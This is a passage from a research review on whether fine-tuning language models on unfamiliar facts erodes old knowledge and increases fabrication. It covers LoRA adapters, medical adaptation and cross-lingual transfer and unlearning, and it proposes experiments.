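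The researchers then continued training on between 1,000 and 16,000 new people. Performance on the original 64,000 collapsed, mostly within about a hundred steps, when the model had still learned very little about the new people. Larger groups of new people caused larger losses. The model retained some old facts and eventually learned about the new people too.

This order differs from the short-answer experiments of Gekhman and colleagues, where the damage grew as the model memorised the unknown facts. The researchers propose that the model starts out making confident but wrong predictions about the new names, and that the many updates needed to correct them damage its existing knowledge. If this also happens in large models, stopping early would be a poor safeguard, since the model could be damaged before it has learned the new facts.

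Replay, which mixes old material into the new training data, reduced the final loss and helped the model recover old facts, but it did not remove the early drop. With 4,000 new people, the researchers varied each old person's chance of appearing from 1/32 to 2 times that of each new person. Because there were 16 times as many old people, their biographies made up between a third and 97% of the training text.

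Attention hardly changed during this stage. A simpler network with no attention layers, trained to link 8,192 random keys to values, forgot in much the same way when it learned new pairs. These results suggest that the forgetting occurs in the feed-forward layers, as do the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, but Dang and colleagues found that training on unknown facts weakened attention to names. The training formats may explain the difference. Dang's model was trained on biographies and then on questions, while the small network continued training on the same kind of text, so its attention to names did not need to change.

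The small network was trained only on biographies, and the new people had the same kinds of names and attributes as the old ones. Under the interference account, such overlap is close to the worst case. A textbook on kidney disease should overlap much less with most of what a large general model has learned. The researchers suggest testing new knowledge on independent topics.

### Questions and answers trained as running text

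Dang and colleagues combined features of both methods in the continued-pretraining runs described earlier, in which one type of fact was unknown in each run. They computed the loss on every token, but the text consisted of direct questions and answers.

The damage depended on the type of fact as well as the number of updates. With the default settings, training on unknown universities barely changed accuracy on known ones, from 43.0% to 42.6%. With ten times as much data, accuracy fell from 66.4% to 1.4%. The test counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer under any one of five prompts, so the model failed almost every question about universities under all five.

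When all the facts were known, the extra data did no harm but a smaller batch size did, so part of the damage with small batches came from the training settings.

With the larger dataset, the harm also spread between related types of facts. Training on unknown facts about people's universities lowered accuracy on known facts about their university subjects from 54.5% to 33.3%, even though every training example about subjects concerned a known person. Accuracy on birth and death years fell by less than 2 points. Calculating the loss on all the text evidently gives little protection by itself. The experiment did not use varied documents, so it cannot show whether they would protect against the harm.

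### How many facts fit in an adapter?

Companies often adapt a model with LoRA because it is cheap. What it adds to each original weight matrix $W_0$ is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) adapted the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using the smallest possible rank, $r = 1$, so each added matrix was the product of one column and one row. They trained for ten epochs on up to 3,000 facts that the model did not know, taken from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. They tested the model on 21,036 questions, including the training questions, with ten prompts for each.

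Even with this tiny adapter, the model learned 98% of the 3,000 facts, but it lost other abilities. In the table, "known facts lost" counts the questions, out of 2,732, that the original model answered correctly under every prompt and the adapted model answered correctly under none. A dash marks a missing figure.

| New facts in training | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | Questions declined | Known facts lost |
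|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 38.2 | 3,189 | – |
| 1 | 68.2 | 35.9 | 758 | 5 |
| 10 | 61.5 | 30.5 | 0 | 409 |
| 50 | 66.0 | 30.6 | 0 | 392 |
| 100 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 1 | 314 |
| 500 | 64.9 | 29.0 | – | – |
| 3,000 | 57.9 | 29.4 | – | – |

Training on ten facts did more harm than training on a hundred, so the damage does not grow steadily with the number of facts, and there is no single safe number. After training on ten, the model answered "Alençon", a town in France, 9,393 times. Repeating a handful of examples at a high learning rate seems to have trained it to give the same few answers over and over. Ghosh and colleagues found that LoRA reduced errors compared with full fine-tuning, but these results show that an adapter can still do serious damage.

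The clearest evidence of fabrication comes from the refusals. The original model declined about 15% of the questions, often saying it could not find any information. After training on ten facts, it declined none. It answered only about 23 of the previously declined questions correctly under every prompt, a figure calculated from the published shares. For example, when asked where John Bigger died, the original model said it could not verify this, while the adapted model wrongly answered "London".

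This change may come from the format of the training examples, which were all short, direct answers, rather than from the unfamiliar facts. When Pletenev and colleagues added ten known facts to a single unknown one, refusals also fell to zero. Training on known facts alone would show whether the format is enough to cause the change.

They also tried adding known facts or paraphrases of the new questions. Ten paraphrases per fact helped the model learn faster and limited the drop in its TruthfulQA score, but with 3,000 new facts its MMLU score fell to 44.1%. Adding one known fact per new fact worked better. It reduced the overall rate at which facts became less reliable in every training set with ten or more new facts, and with 3,000 new facts it kept the MMLU score at 62.3%.

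Adding ten known facts to the training data for each new one often did more harm than good. With 100 new facts, the number of known facts lost rose from 314 to 618, and with 3,000, the model learned only 48% of the new facts. The additions also multiplied the number of training updates, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the extra examples' content from the effect of more updates. Some of the benefit of adding known facts may come from practice, since the same facts could also appear in the test.

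### Medical models and the models they came from

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten released medical models with the general models they were built from. Many of the medical models had undergone continued pretraining on research articles from PubMed, a biomedical database. The researchers chose the best prompt for each model separately and counted a win or a loss only if the difference was statistically significant.

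| Type of test | Examples in prompt | Medical model better (%) | No clear difference (%) | Medical model worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 0 | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge | 3 | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Medical knowledge, option letters only | 0 | 16.9 | 68.5 | 14.6 |
| Medical knowledge, option letters only | 3 | 11.2 | 74.2 | 14.6 |
| Patient notes | 0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
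| Patient notes | 3 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |

Medical training lowered scores more often than it raised them, but much of the loss had little to do with facts. When the researchers made the models choose among the option letters instead of writing freely, the share of losses on medical knowledge fell by more than half. Many models had apparently become worse at stating an answer in the expected form. One of them, BioMedGPT-LM, often refused to answer or wrote irrelevant text when given patient notes.

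The same problem can exaggerate the gains. Clinical-Camel, built on Llama 2 70B, did better than its base model on 87.5% of the patient-note tests when the prompt contained no examples, but on none when it contained three. Its training data included conversations, and the base model had not been trained to follow instructions, so part of the advantage probably came from training in how to respond.

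Further training on PubMed articles helped BioMistral 7B on tests of medical knowledge. When given three examples, it was significantly better than its starting model on 46.2% of these tests and never significantly worse. On patient notes, which look quite different from research articles, it did worse than its starting model more often than it did better. After the models were fine-tuned on each test's own training questions, the medical ones had an average advantage of 1.6% on knowledge and none on notes.

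None of these multiple-choice results measure fabrication, such as whether a model would invent a drug interaction when a doctor asks an open question. Jeong and colleagues also did not measure how much of the medical text was new to each model. They point out that the general models may already have been pretrained on the same articles, in which case a tie could mean there was little left to learn.

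*Baichuan-M1* (2025), a paper on a Chinese medical model, reports a related difficulty. In preliminary experiments, its developers found it hard to improve a finished base model's medical ability through continued training without losing general ability. The paper suggests that increasing the share of medical text or changing the learning rate may not be enough to solve this.

### Unfamiliar truths and familiar mistakes

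Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, did control what the models knew. They took multiple-choice questions from medicine, history, engineering and law, and recorded how each base model answered them after seeing a few solved examples. They then built three training sets of equal size for each subject and model:

- questions that the base model answered correctly, with the correct answers
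- questions that it answered wrongly, with the correct answers
- the same questions that it answered wrongly, with its own wrong answers

Each answer came with an explanation, and the researchers added an equal amount of general instruction data. The table shows accuracy on MMLU questions from other subjects, averaged over the four training subjects.

| Base model | Known, correct answers (%) | Unknown, correct answers (%) | Unknown, model's own wrong answers (%) |
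|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 39.6 | 32.6 | 35.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.1 | 37.2 | 49.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.1 | 58.6 | 63.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.6 | 39.1 | 46.6 |

Models trained on correct answers performed worse than models trained on their own incorrect answers. The last two columns use the same questions, so question difficulty cannot explain the gap. Known questions have an average advantage of 10.2 points over unknown questions in this table. The paper's text gives 14.57, which does not match its own figures.

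However, multiple choice may exaggerate the harm. The base model ranked a wrong option highest on every question in the unknown set, so it could reduce its loss by learning to avoid its top-ranked option, which would lower its score in any subject. Training it on its own wrong answers would instead reinforce its existing choices. The results show that contradicting a model's existing answers can lower its scores across subjects, but learning to avoid its top-ranked option would not lead a model to invent claims in free text.

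The harm shrank considerably when the researchers put the necessary knowledge into each training request, so that the model could read the answer instead of having to memorise it. They also found that training only on data that fully agreed with the model's existing answers was not always best. The similarity between the model's answers before and after training was a better guide to performance.

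### Adding knowledge with less damage

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* that medical adaptation improved models' factual performance. They trained eight Qwen models on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text, then merged each with its original version by interpolating between their parameters, to try to preserve the ability to follow instructions. Scores on medical multiple-choice questions rose, and a judge model also rated open answers as more factual.

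The answers improved in style before substance. The judge's overall preference for the adapted models reached 90% of its final gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for multiple-choice accuracy, though the difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Ratings for clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, while those for factuality rose until the end. On HealthBench, which scores health conversations by criteria that doctors wrote, only two of the eight models finished with higher scores than their originals. A developer who stopped training when the answers sounded expert could therefore release a model that knows little more than before.

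Evidence from law and accounting is also favourable. Doll and colleagues describe work by Malaquias Junior and colleagues (2025), who continued pretraining Qwen 2.5 models on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting texts. The specialised models beat the general ones at every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The study measured how much probability the models gave to the right options, so it shows that they recognised correct answers better, but it does not show how often they invent answers. Wu and colleagues measured long answers and found that removing unfamiliar claims from training data that covered medicine and finance made biographies more truthful. A model could therefore score better on exams and also fabricate more.

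Adding knowledge seems safest when the model has already seen it in training. In another experiment in *How do language models learn facts?*, 8,000 of 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the rest in the pretraining data. After pretraining, the model correctly answered about half of the questions on the other 120,000. Further training on those rarer people raised this to nearly 70%, without the sudden loss that training on new people had caused. The same may apply to a general model already trained on some medical text, which could explain why specialist pretraining often does no visible harm.

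The experiments suggest teaching entirely new facts through varied documents rather than bare questions and answers, with older material mixed in throughout. Doll and colleagues cite evidence from Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) that such replay preserves earlier abilities in continued pretraining, though the experiment with invented people suggests that it will not preserve every fact. Another option is Prereq-Tune, which teaches the facts before the task. When a fact must be exact or changes often, such as a dose or a price, supplying the document with the request means the model does not have to store the fact.

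The evidence that learning new facts can displace similar old ones is strong in small or artificial settings, and Pletenev and colleagues' results extend it to a released 8-billion-parameter model. The evidence that this makes medical, legal or financial models make up more facts is much weaker. The medical comparisons did not measure what was new to the models, and the experiment that did used only multiple-choice questions. A developer can test for the risk before release by comparing the specialist model with the original on three sets of questions: old facts from neighbouring topics, new facts from the training documents, and invented drugs, cases or products that both models should decline to describe.

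## Does the effect cross from one language to another?

Nearly all the experiments described so far trained and tested models in English. Extending them to other languages makes it harder to define an unknown fact, because the same model may answer a question correctly in English but incorrectly in Tamil. SLiCK, the repeated-questioning test by Gekhman and colleagues, could then label the fact HighlyKnown in English and Unknown in Tamil.

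Whether fine-tuning on unknown facts in one language increases errors in that language is a separate question from whether it increases errors in other languages.

### One fact in two languages

A researcher could ask a model, in English and in Tamil, for the birth year of Ada Lindqvist, an invented architect born in 1931. The model might answer correctly in both languages, only in English, only in Tamil, or in neither.

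| Case | Answer in English | Answer in Tamil | Status in English training data | Status in Tamil training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known in both languages | 1931 | 1931 | Known | Known |
| Known only in English | 1931 | Wrong | Known | Unknown |
| Known only in Tamil | Wrong | 1931 | Unknown | Known |
| Known in neither | Wrong | Wrong | Unknown | Unknown |

Facts known only in English matter most in practice, because developers often make instruction data for other languages by translating English data. Translation keeps the same facts but can change how many of them are unknown. Let $u_E$ be the share of facts unknown in English, $k$ the share of the known ones that the model can also recall in Tamil, and $j$ the share of the unknown ones that it can recall in Tamil. The unknown share after translation is then

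$$u_T = 1 - (1-u_E)\,k - u_E\, j$$

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) provide a rough value for $k$ in *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B 50 common-sense questions, such as what bees produce, in 17 languages. The model answered all 50 correctly in English, 36 in Tamil and 27 in Zulu. Becker and colleagues found that roughly a fifth of the facts in the Open Assistant data were unknown to Qwen 3 4B. If a fifth of the facts in an English dataset are unknown, and the model cannot recall any of those in the other language either, the unknown share would rise from 20% to about 42% in Tamil and 57% in Zulu.

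These figures are only illustrative. Some of the wrong answers may come from a misread question or a poor translation, and facts about obscure people probably transfer between languages less often than facts about bees. The gap also depends on the model and the language. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 86% of the questions in Tamil, and Llama answered all of them in Chinese and French.

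Training a model in Tamil on a fact it knows only in English might do less harm than training it on a fact it doesn't know at all. The parameters already store the fact, so training could mainly teach the model to recall it when asked in Tamil, much as training on MaybeKnown facts helped in the short-answer experiments. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) gives some support to this idea. When the researchers fine-tuned a model in one language and questioned it in another, its answers often improved greatly if they told it to reply in the fine-tuning language. The model could apparently recall the information but not express it in the language of the question.

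Models may also make more errors in some languages even before fine-tuning. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes conflicting evidence. A study of 19 languages found lower FActScores in low-resource languages, those with little pretraining text, but a study of 30 languages found no notable link between resources and hallucination. A high error rate in Tamil after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning did damage, unless researchers also know the earlier rate.

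### Training and testing in the same language

There appears to be no published experiment that sorts facts with a SLiCK-style test in another language and then varies how many unknown ones the model trains on. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Domain-specific Data Selection*, came closest, with Chinese questions about finance. They drew ten answers $r_1, \dots, r_{10}$ to each training question from the model before fine-tuning. A second model judged whether each one implied the reference answer $a$:

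$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathbb{1}[\,r_j \text{ implies } a\,]$$

An alignment of zero resembles SLiCK's Unknown category, though it is based on far fewer attempts. A second score measured how much the ten answers agreed. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the 5,000 highest-scoring examples out of 40,000 and tested it on 7,173 multiple-choice questions in Chinese.

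| Chinese training data | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 48.35 |
| All 40,000 examples | 47.84 |
| 5,000 chosen at random | 48.64 |
| 5,000 chosen by alignment | 49.07 |
| 5,000 chosen by both scores | 49.51 |

The results favour familiar examples only slightly. The best selection beat the random one by 0.87 points, and almost three quarters of that gain came from one of the ten exam categories. The average gain over the other nine was 0.27 points. The method also removed repetitive and low-quality examples, which could explain some of the difference. Zhong and colleagues showed that the familiarity scores helped beyond these filters on English medical data (49.83 with alignment, 48.52 without either score), but they did not report this check for Chinese.

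Comparing native and translated instructions is another indirect test. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models on examples that native speakers had written in Spanish, Russian or Chinese, and on equal numbers of examples translated from English. Translated examples can do harm because they contain translation mistakes or because their content comes from the English-speaking world. To separate these causes, the team also translated the native examples into English and back, which adds mistakes from two translations but keeps the local content.

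The table gives calculated averages for four models on CMMLU, a set of Chinese exam questions that includes Chinese culture.

| Chinese instruction data | Accuracy at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ (%) | Accuracy at $10^{-4}$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by native speakers | 57.9 | 58.0 |
| Native, translated to English and back | – | 56.9 |
| Translated from English | 57.9 | 55.5 |

At the higher rate, training on translated data lowered the models' accuracy by about 2.5 points. Translation mistakes seem to explain part of this loss, because training on round-trip translations lowered accuracy by 1.1 points compared with training on the untouched native data. The remaining 1.4 points must come from the examples themselves. Chen and colleagues conclude that the translated data lacks local knowledge. That would explain why it failed to help, but the models also lost accuracy they had kept at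 the lower rate, when training presumably changed them very little. Facts the models could not recall in Chinese would explain such a loss, as would subject matter or style unsuited to the exam. The team did not label which facts the models knew.

The evidence in Russian is weaker. On TyDi QA, a question-answering test, the round-trip data beat data translated from English in only six of ten comparisons. The Russian training sets contained just 423 examples.

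Open-ended answers also show a decline. In *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) trained models on Dolly's 15,000 English instructions, with and without automatic translations into French, Portuguese and Russian. Fluent speakers rated the factual accuracy of the answers from 0 to 2.

| Model | Training data | English | Average of the other three languages |
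|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | English only | 1.80 | 1.46 |
| Llama 2 13B | English and translations | 1.79 | 1.24 |
| Tower 7B | English only | 1.87 | 1.31 |
| Tower 7B | English and translations | 1.82 | 1.26 |

Adding the translations barely changed Llama's accuracy in English but lowered it by 0.22 in the other languages. We would expect this if the model knew many of the facts only in English. But mistakes in the translations could also lower accuracy, and the ratings cover only 30 instructions. Tower, which had more multilingual pretraining, lost about 0.05 both in English and in the other languages.

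The gap between English and the other languages already existed in the Llama model trained only on English. That model explained sports popular in the United States well when asked in English, but often made up the rules when asked in the other languages.

### How far new facts travel

To study how models learn new facts in different languages, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 questions and answers about an imaginary future, such as how people track their health in 2048 ("genetic analytics"). They translated these into 16 other languages. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B answered less than 1% of the questions correctly on average. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of each model in each language and tested it with reworded questions.

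In the ten high-resource languages, GPT-4o-mini reached about 80% accuracy after three epochs and eventually passed 90%. In the seven low-resource languages, it needed eight epochs to reach 80% and then stopped improving. In the first short-answer experiments, the harm appeared only as the model learned the unknown facts, so three epochs of training in a low-resource language such as Zulu might look harmless just because the model had learned fewer of them.

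Facts learned in one language carried over only partly to others. After training in English, GPT-4o-mini answered 97% of the questions correctly in English and 19% in Zulu. Facts transferred more easily between related languages, such as Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. When the researchers taught the model one answer in English and a conflicting one in Turkmen, its answers in other languages matched the English one 70% of the time on average.

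In another experiment, which comes closer to measuring damage, Wang and colleagues trained models to give false answers to the common-sense questions, for instance that water in a freezer turns into steam. After one epoch, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy had fallen from 100% to around 40% in English and from 84% to around 5% in Turkmen. Existing knowledge therefore seems easier to override in a low-resource language. But this training targeted the facts being tested, whereas the short-answer experiments found losses on facts absent from training.

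Wang and colleagues do not report whether learning the imaginary facts made the models worse at the common-sense questions, though they had everything needed to find out. Their data and code are public. Asking the models trained on imaginary facts the 50 common-sense questions in all 17 languages would test both for harm within a language and for its spread to others. The questions may be too easy to reveal mild damage in English, but the models did worse in Tamil and Zulu, so a loss would be easier to detect there.

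In *CCL-XCoT*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found even less transfer in specialist training. They fine-tuned Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca and 10,000 English examples about Singaporean culture, then asked the models 500 factual questions on the same subject in other languages. Language experts judged what share of the answers were "hallucination-free".

| Training | Model | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
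|---|---|---|---|---|
| English examples only | Gemma 7B | 9% | 16% | 1% |
| English examples only | Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 18% | 2% |
| Reasoning in English first | Gemma 7B | 48% | 55% | 38% |
| Reasoning in English first | Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 41% | 43% |

An answer counts as hallucination-free only if it answers the question in full and contains no factual errors. For example, a response to a question about the meaning and origin of Singapore's "kampong spirit" fails if it correctly describes a strong sense of community but leaves out its origin in early villages. The measure therefore counts omissions as well as false claims. In Tamil, more than 90% of the failures were answers unrelated to the question, which suggests that the models struggled to understand Tamil or respond in it.

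The last two rows show models that Zheng and colleagues trained to work out the answer in English before replying in the user's language. The large improvement suggests that much of the knowledge was available through English. The training also included 3,000 worked examples for each target language, so some of the gain may come from practice in Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

These results do not show that unknown facts cause hallucination in other languages. Zheng and colleagues did not vary how many of the training facts were unknown. Their main comparison also has no score for either model before fine-tuning, so the models could have been equally poor at these questions from the start.

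Continued pretraining in a new language does not solve the transfer problem either. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers continued pretraining a model on Persian text after removing every mention of the people and things in the test. When asked in Persian for facts it had acquired in English, the model scored 39.9%, compared with a floor of 26.0% for a model without the knowledge. It therefore could not recall most of its English facts in Persian. This score does not measure whether the model kept those facts in English.

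### Whether damage travels too

Fine-tuning a model on a new fact in English could disturb old facts in Tamil, even if the model can recall the new fact mostly in English, because it uses many of the same parameters for both languages. Zhong and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on English medical examples chosen for familiarity and tested it on medical exams in six languages. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy by up to 4.17 points, and accuracy in Russian by 6.25 points, so training in English can evidently improve factual scores in a language with another script. They also report that their selection beat the other methods in every language. That would fit with less damage from unfamiliar facts, but they did not train a matching model on unfamiliar examples alone.

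However, the same starting model's accuracy on Med-HALT, a hallucination benchmark that includes fake medical questions, fell from 51.1% to 42.2% after training on examples chosen by alignment, and to 38.2% after training on a random selection. Zhong and colleagues do not break these results down by language.

Research on machine unlearning shows more directly how forgetting spreads. Unlearning is further training meant to stop a model from producing particular facts, for example to protect someone's privacy. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), forgetting often spread between closely related languages but could weaken considerably between distant ones or across scripts. Unlearning in one language could also affect a second language more than unlearning in the second affected the first. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*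 (2026) describes earlier work in which forgetting in English carried over only partly to other languages, though one team saw performance decline even in unrelated ones.

Unlearning in one language seems to damage another more when the model's internal link between the two is stronger. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* measured this link by how much answers improved when a model could reply in the language of its fine-tuning, and found a correlation of 0.50 between the strength of the link and the damage. This accounts for about a quarter of the variation between language pairs, so other factors must also be important.

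Unlearning, like fine-tuning on unknown facts, can damage facts that nobody meant to remove. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) compared six unlearning methods and found that those that removed the target facts most thoroughly generally did more harm to neighbouring facts. None of the six could reliably control which languages the forgetting spread to. Many answers no longer matched the reference exactly but stayed close to it in meaning, so exact-match scoring can exaggerate how much a model has forgotten.

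Unlearning is only partly comparable to fine-tuning on unknown facts, because it deliberately lowers the probability of chosen answers, while ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of new answers and damages old ones by accident. The unlearning results make it plausible that this damage crosses languages, but they are little help in estimating how large it would be.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's overall ability in a language. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) examined models that lost the ability to translate some languages after training on others. Small models trained on large datasets were the most vulnerable. A model that has become worse at Tamil will answer more Tamil questions wrongly even if it retains the facts. An experiment on factual forgetting therefore needs a comparison model trained on the same amount of English text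 with only known facts.

A habit of guessing could transfer between languages more easily than damage to a model's knowledge of individual facts. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) found that the internal signals separating questions a model can answer from those it cannot appear in similar layers across languages, and that a simple linear adjustment can align them. If these signals affect whether a model answers, training it to answer unfamiliar questions in English might also make it fabricate more in Tamil. The experiments did not test this, because they studied how models recognise unfamiliar questions, not the effects of training on them.

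### Predictions for different scripts

Two of the explanations for forgetting lead to different predictions when the script changes. According to the interference account, new facts damage old facts about subjects that the model represents similarly. In reasoning experiments, Dang and colleagues instead found the most damage on questions that share words with the training questions. The predictions in this table are untested inferences. They assume that the training questions are in English and cover unknown facts about people with English names.

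| Later question about a known person | Interference between names | Shared wording |
|---|---|---|
| English question, English spelling of the name | Damage | Damage |
| Spanish question, same spelling | Damage | Less damage, since few words match |
| Tamil question, name in Tamil script | Damage only if the model represents both spellings similarly | Little damage |
| Tamil question, name in English spelling | Damage | Little damage |
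| English question, name in Tamil script | Less damage | Damage |

The last two rows would separate the explanations best, because each changes only the name or only the rest of the question. They are also realistic, since people who write in Tamil sometimes leave foreign names in the Latin alphabet. Researchers would first have to confirm that the base model can answer such mixed questions, then measure the drop in accuracy from that baseline. An ordinary Tamil question is less informative because it changes both parts, so if accuracy did not fall, the cause could be either the spelling of the name or the wording of the question.

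### Using the four cases as an experiment

The four cases could also show whether translated data is as risky as its count of locally unknown facts suggests. Researchers would run a SLiCK-style test on the same questions in English and Tamil. They would then fine-tune three copies of a model in Tamil, one on facts known in both languages, one on facts known only in English, and one on facts known in neither. The three sets would need to match in size, question types and how similar the names are to each other. Tamil speakers would have to check the translations, because a mistranslated question could make a known fact look unknown.

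After each epoch, the researchers would test all three copies, in Tamil and in English, on separate facts that the base model knew in both languages. They would also ask about invented people to measure fabrication, and record how many training facts each copy had learned. If facts known only in English did as much damage as facts known in neither language, developers would need to filter translated data separately for each target language. If they did little damage or improved recall in Tamil, filtering by what the model knows in English might be enough.
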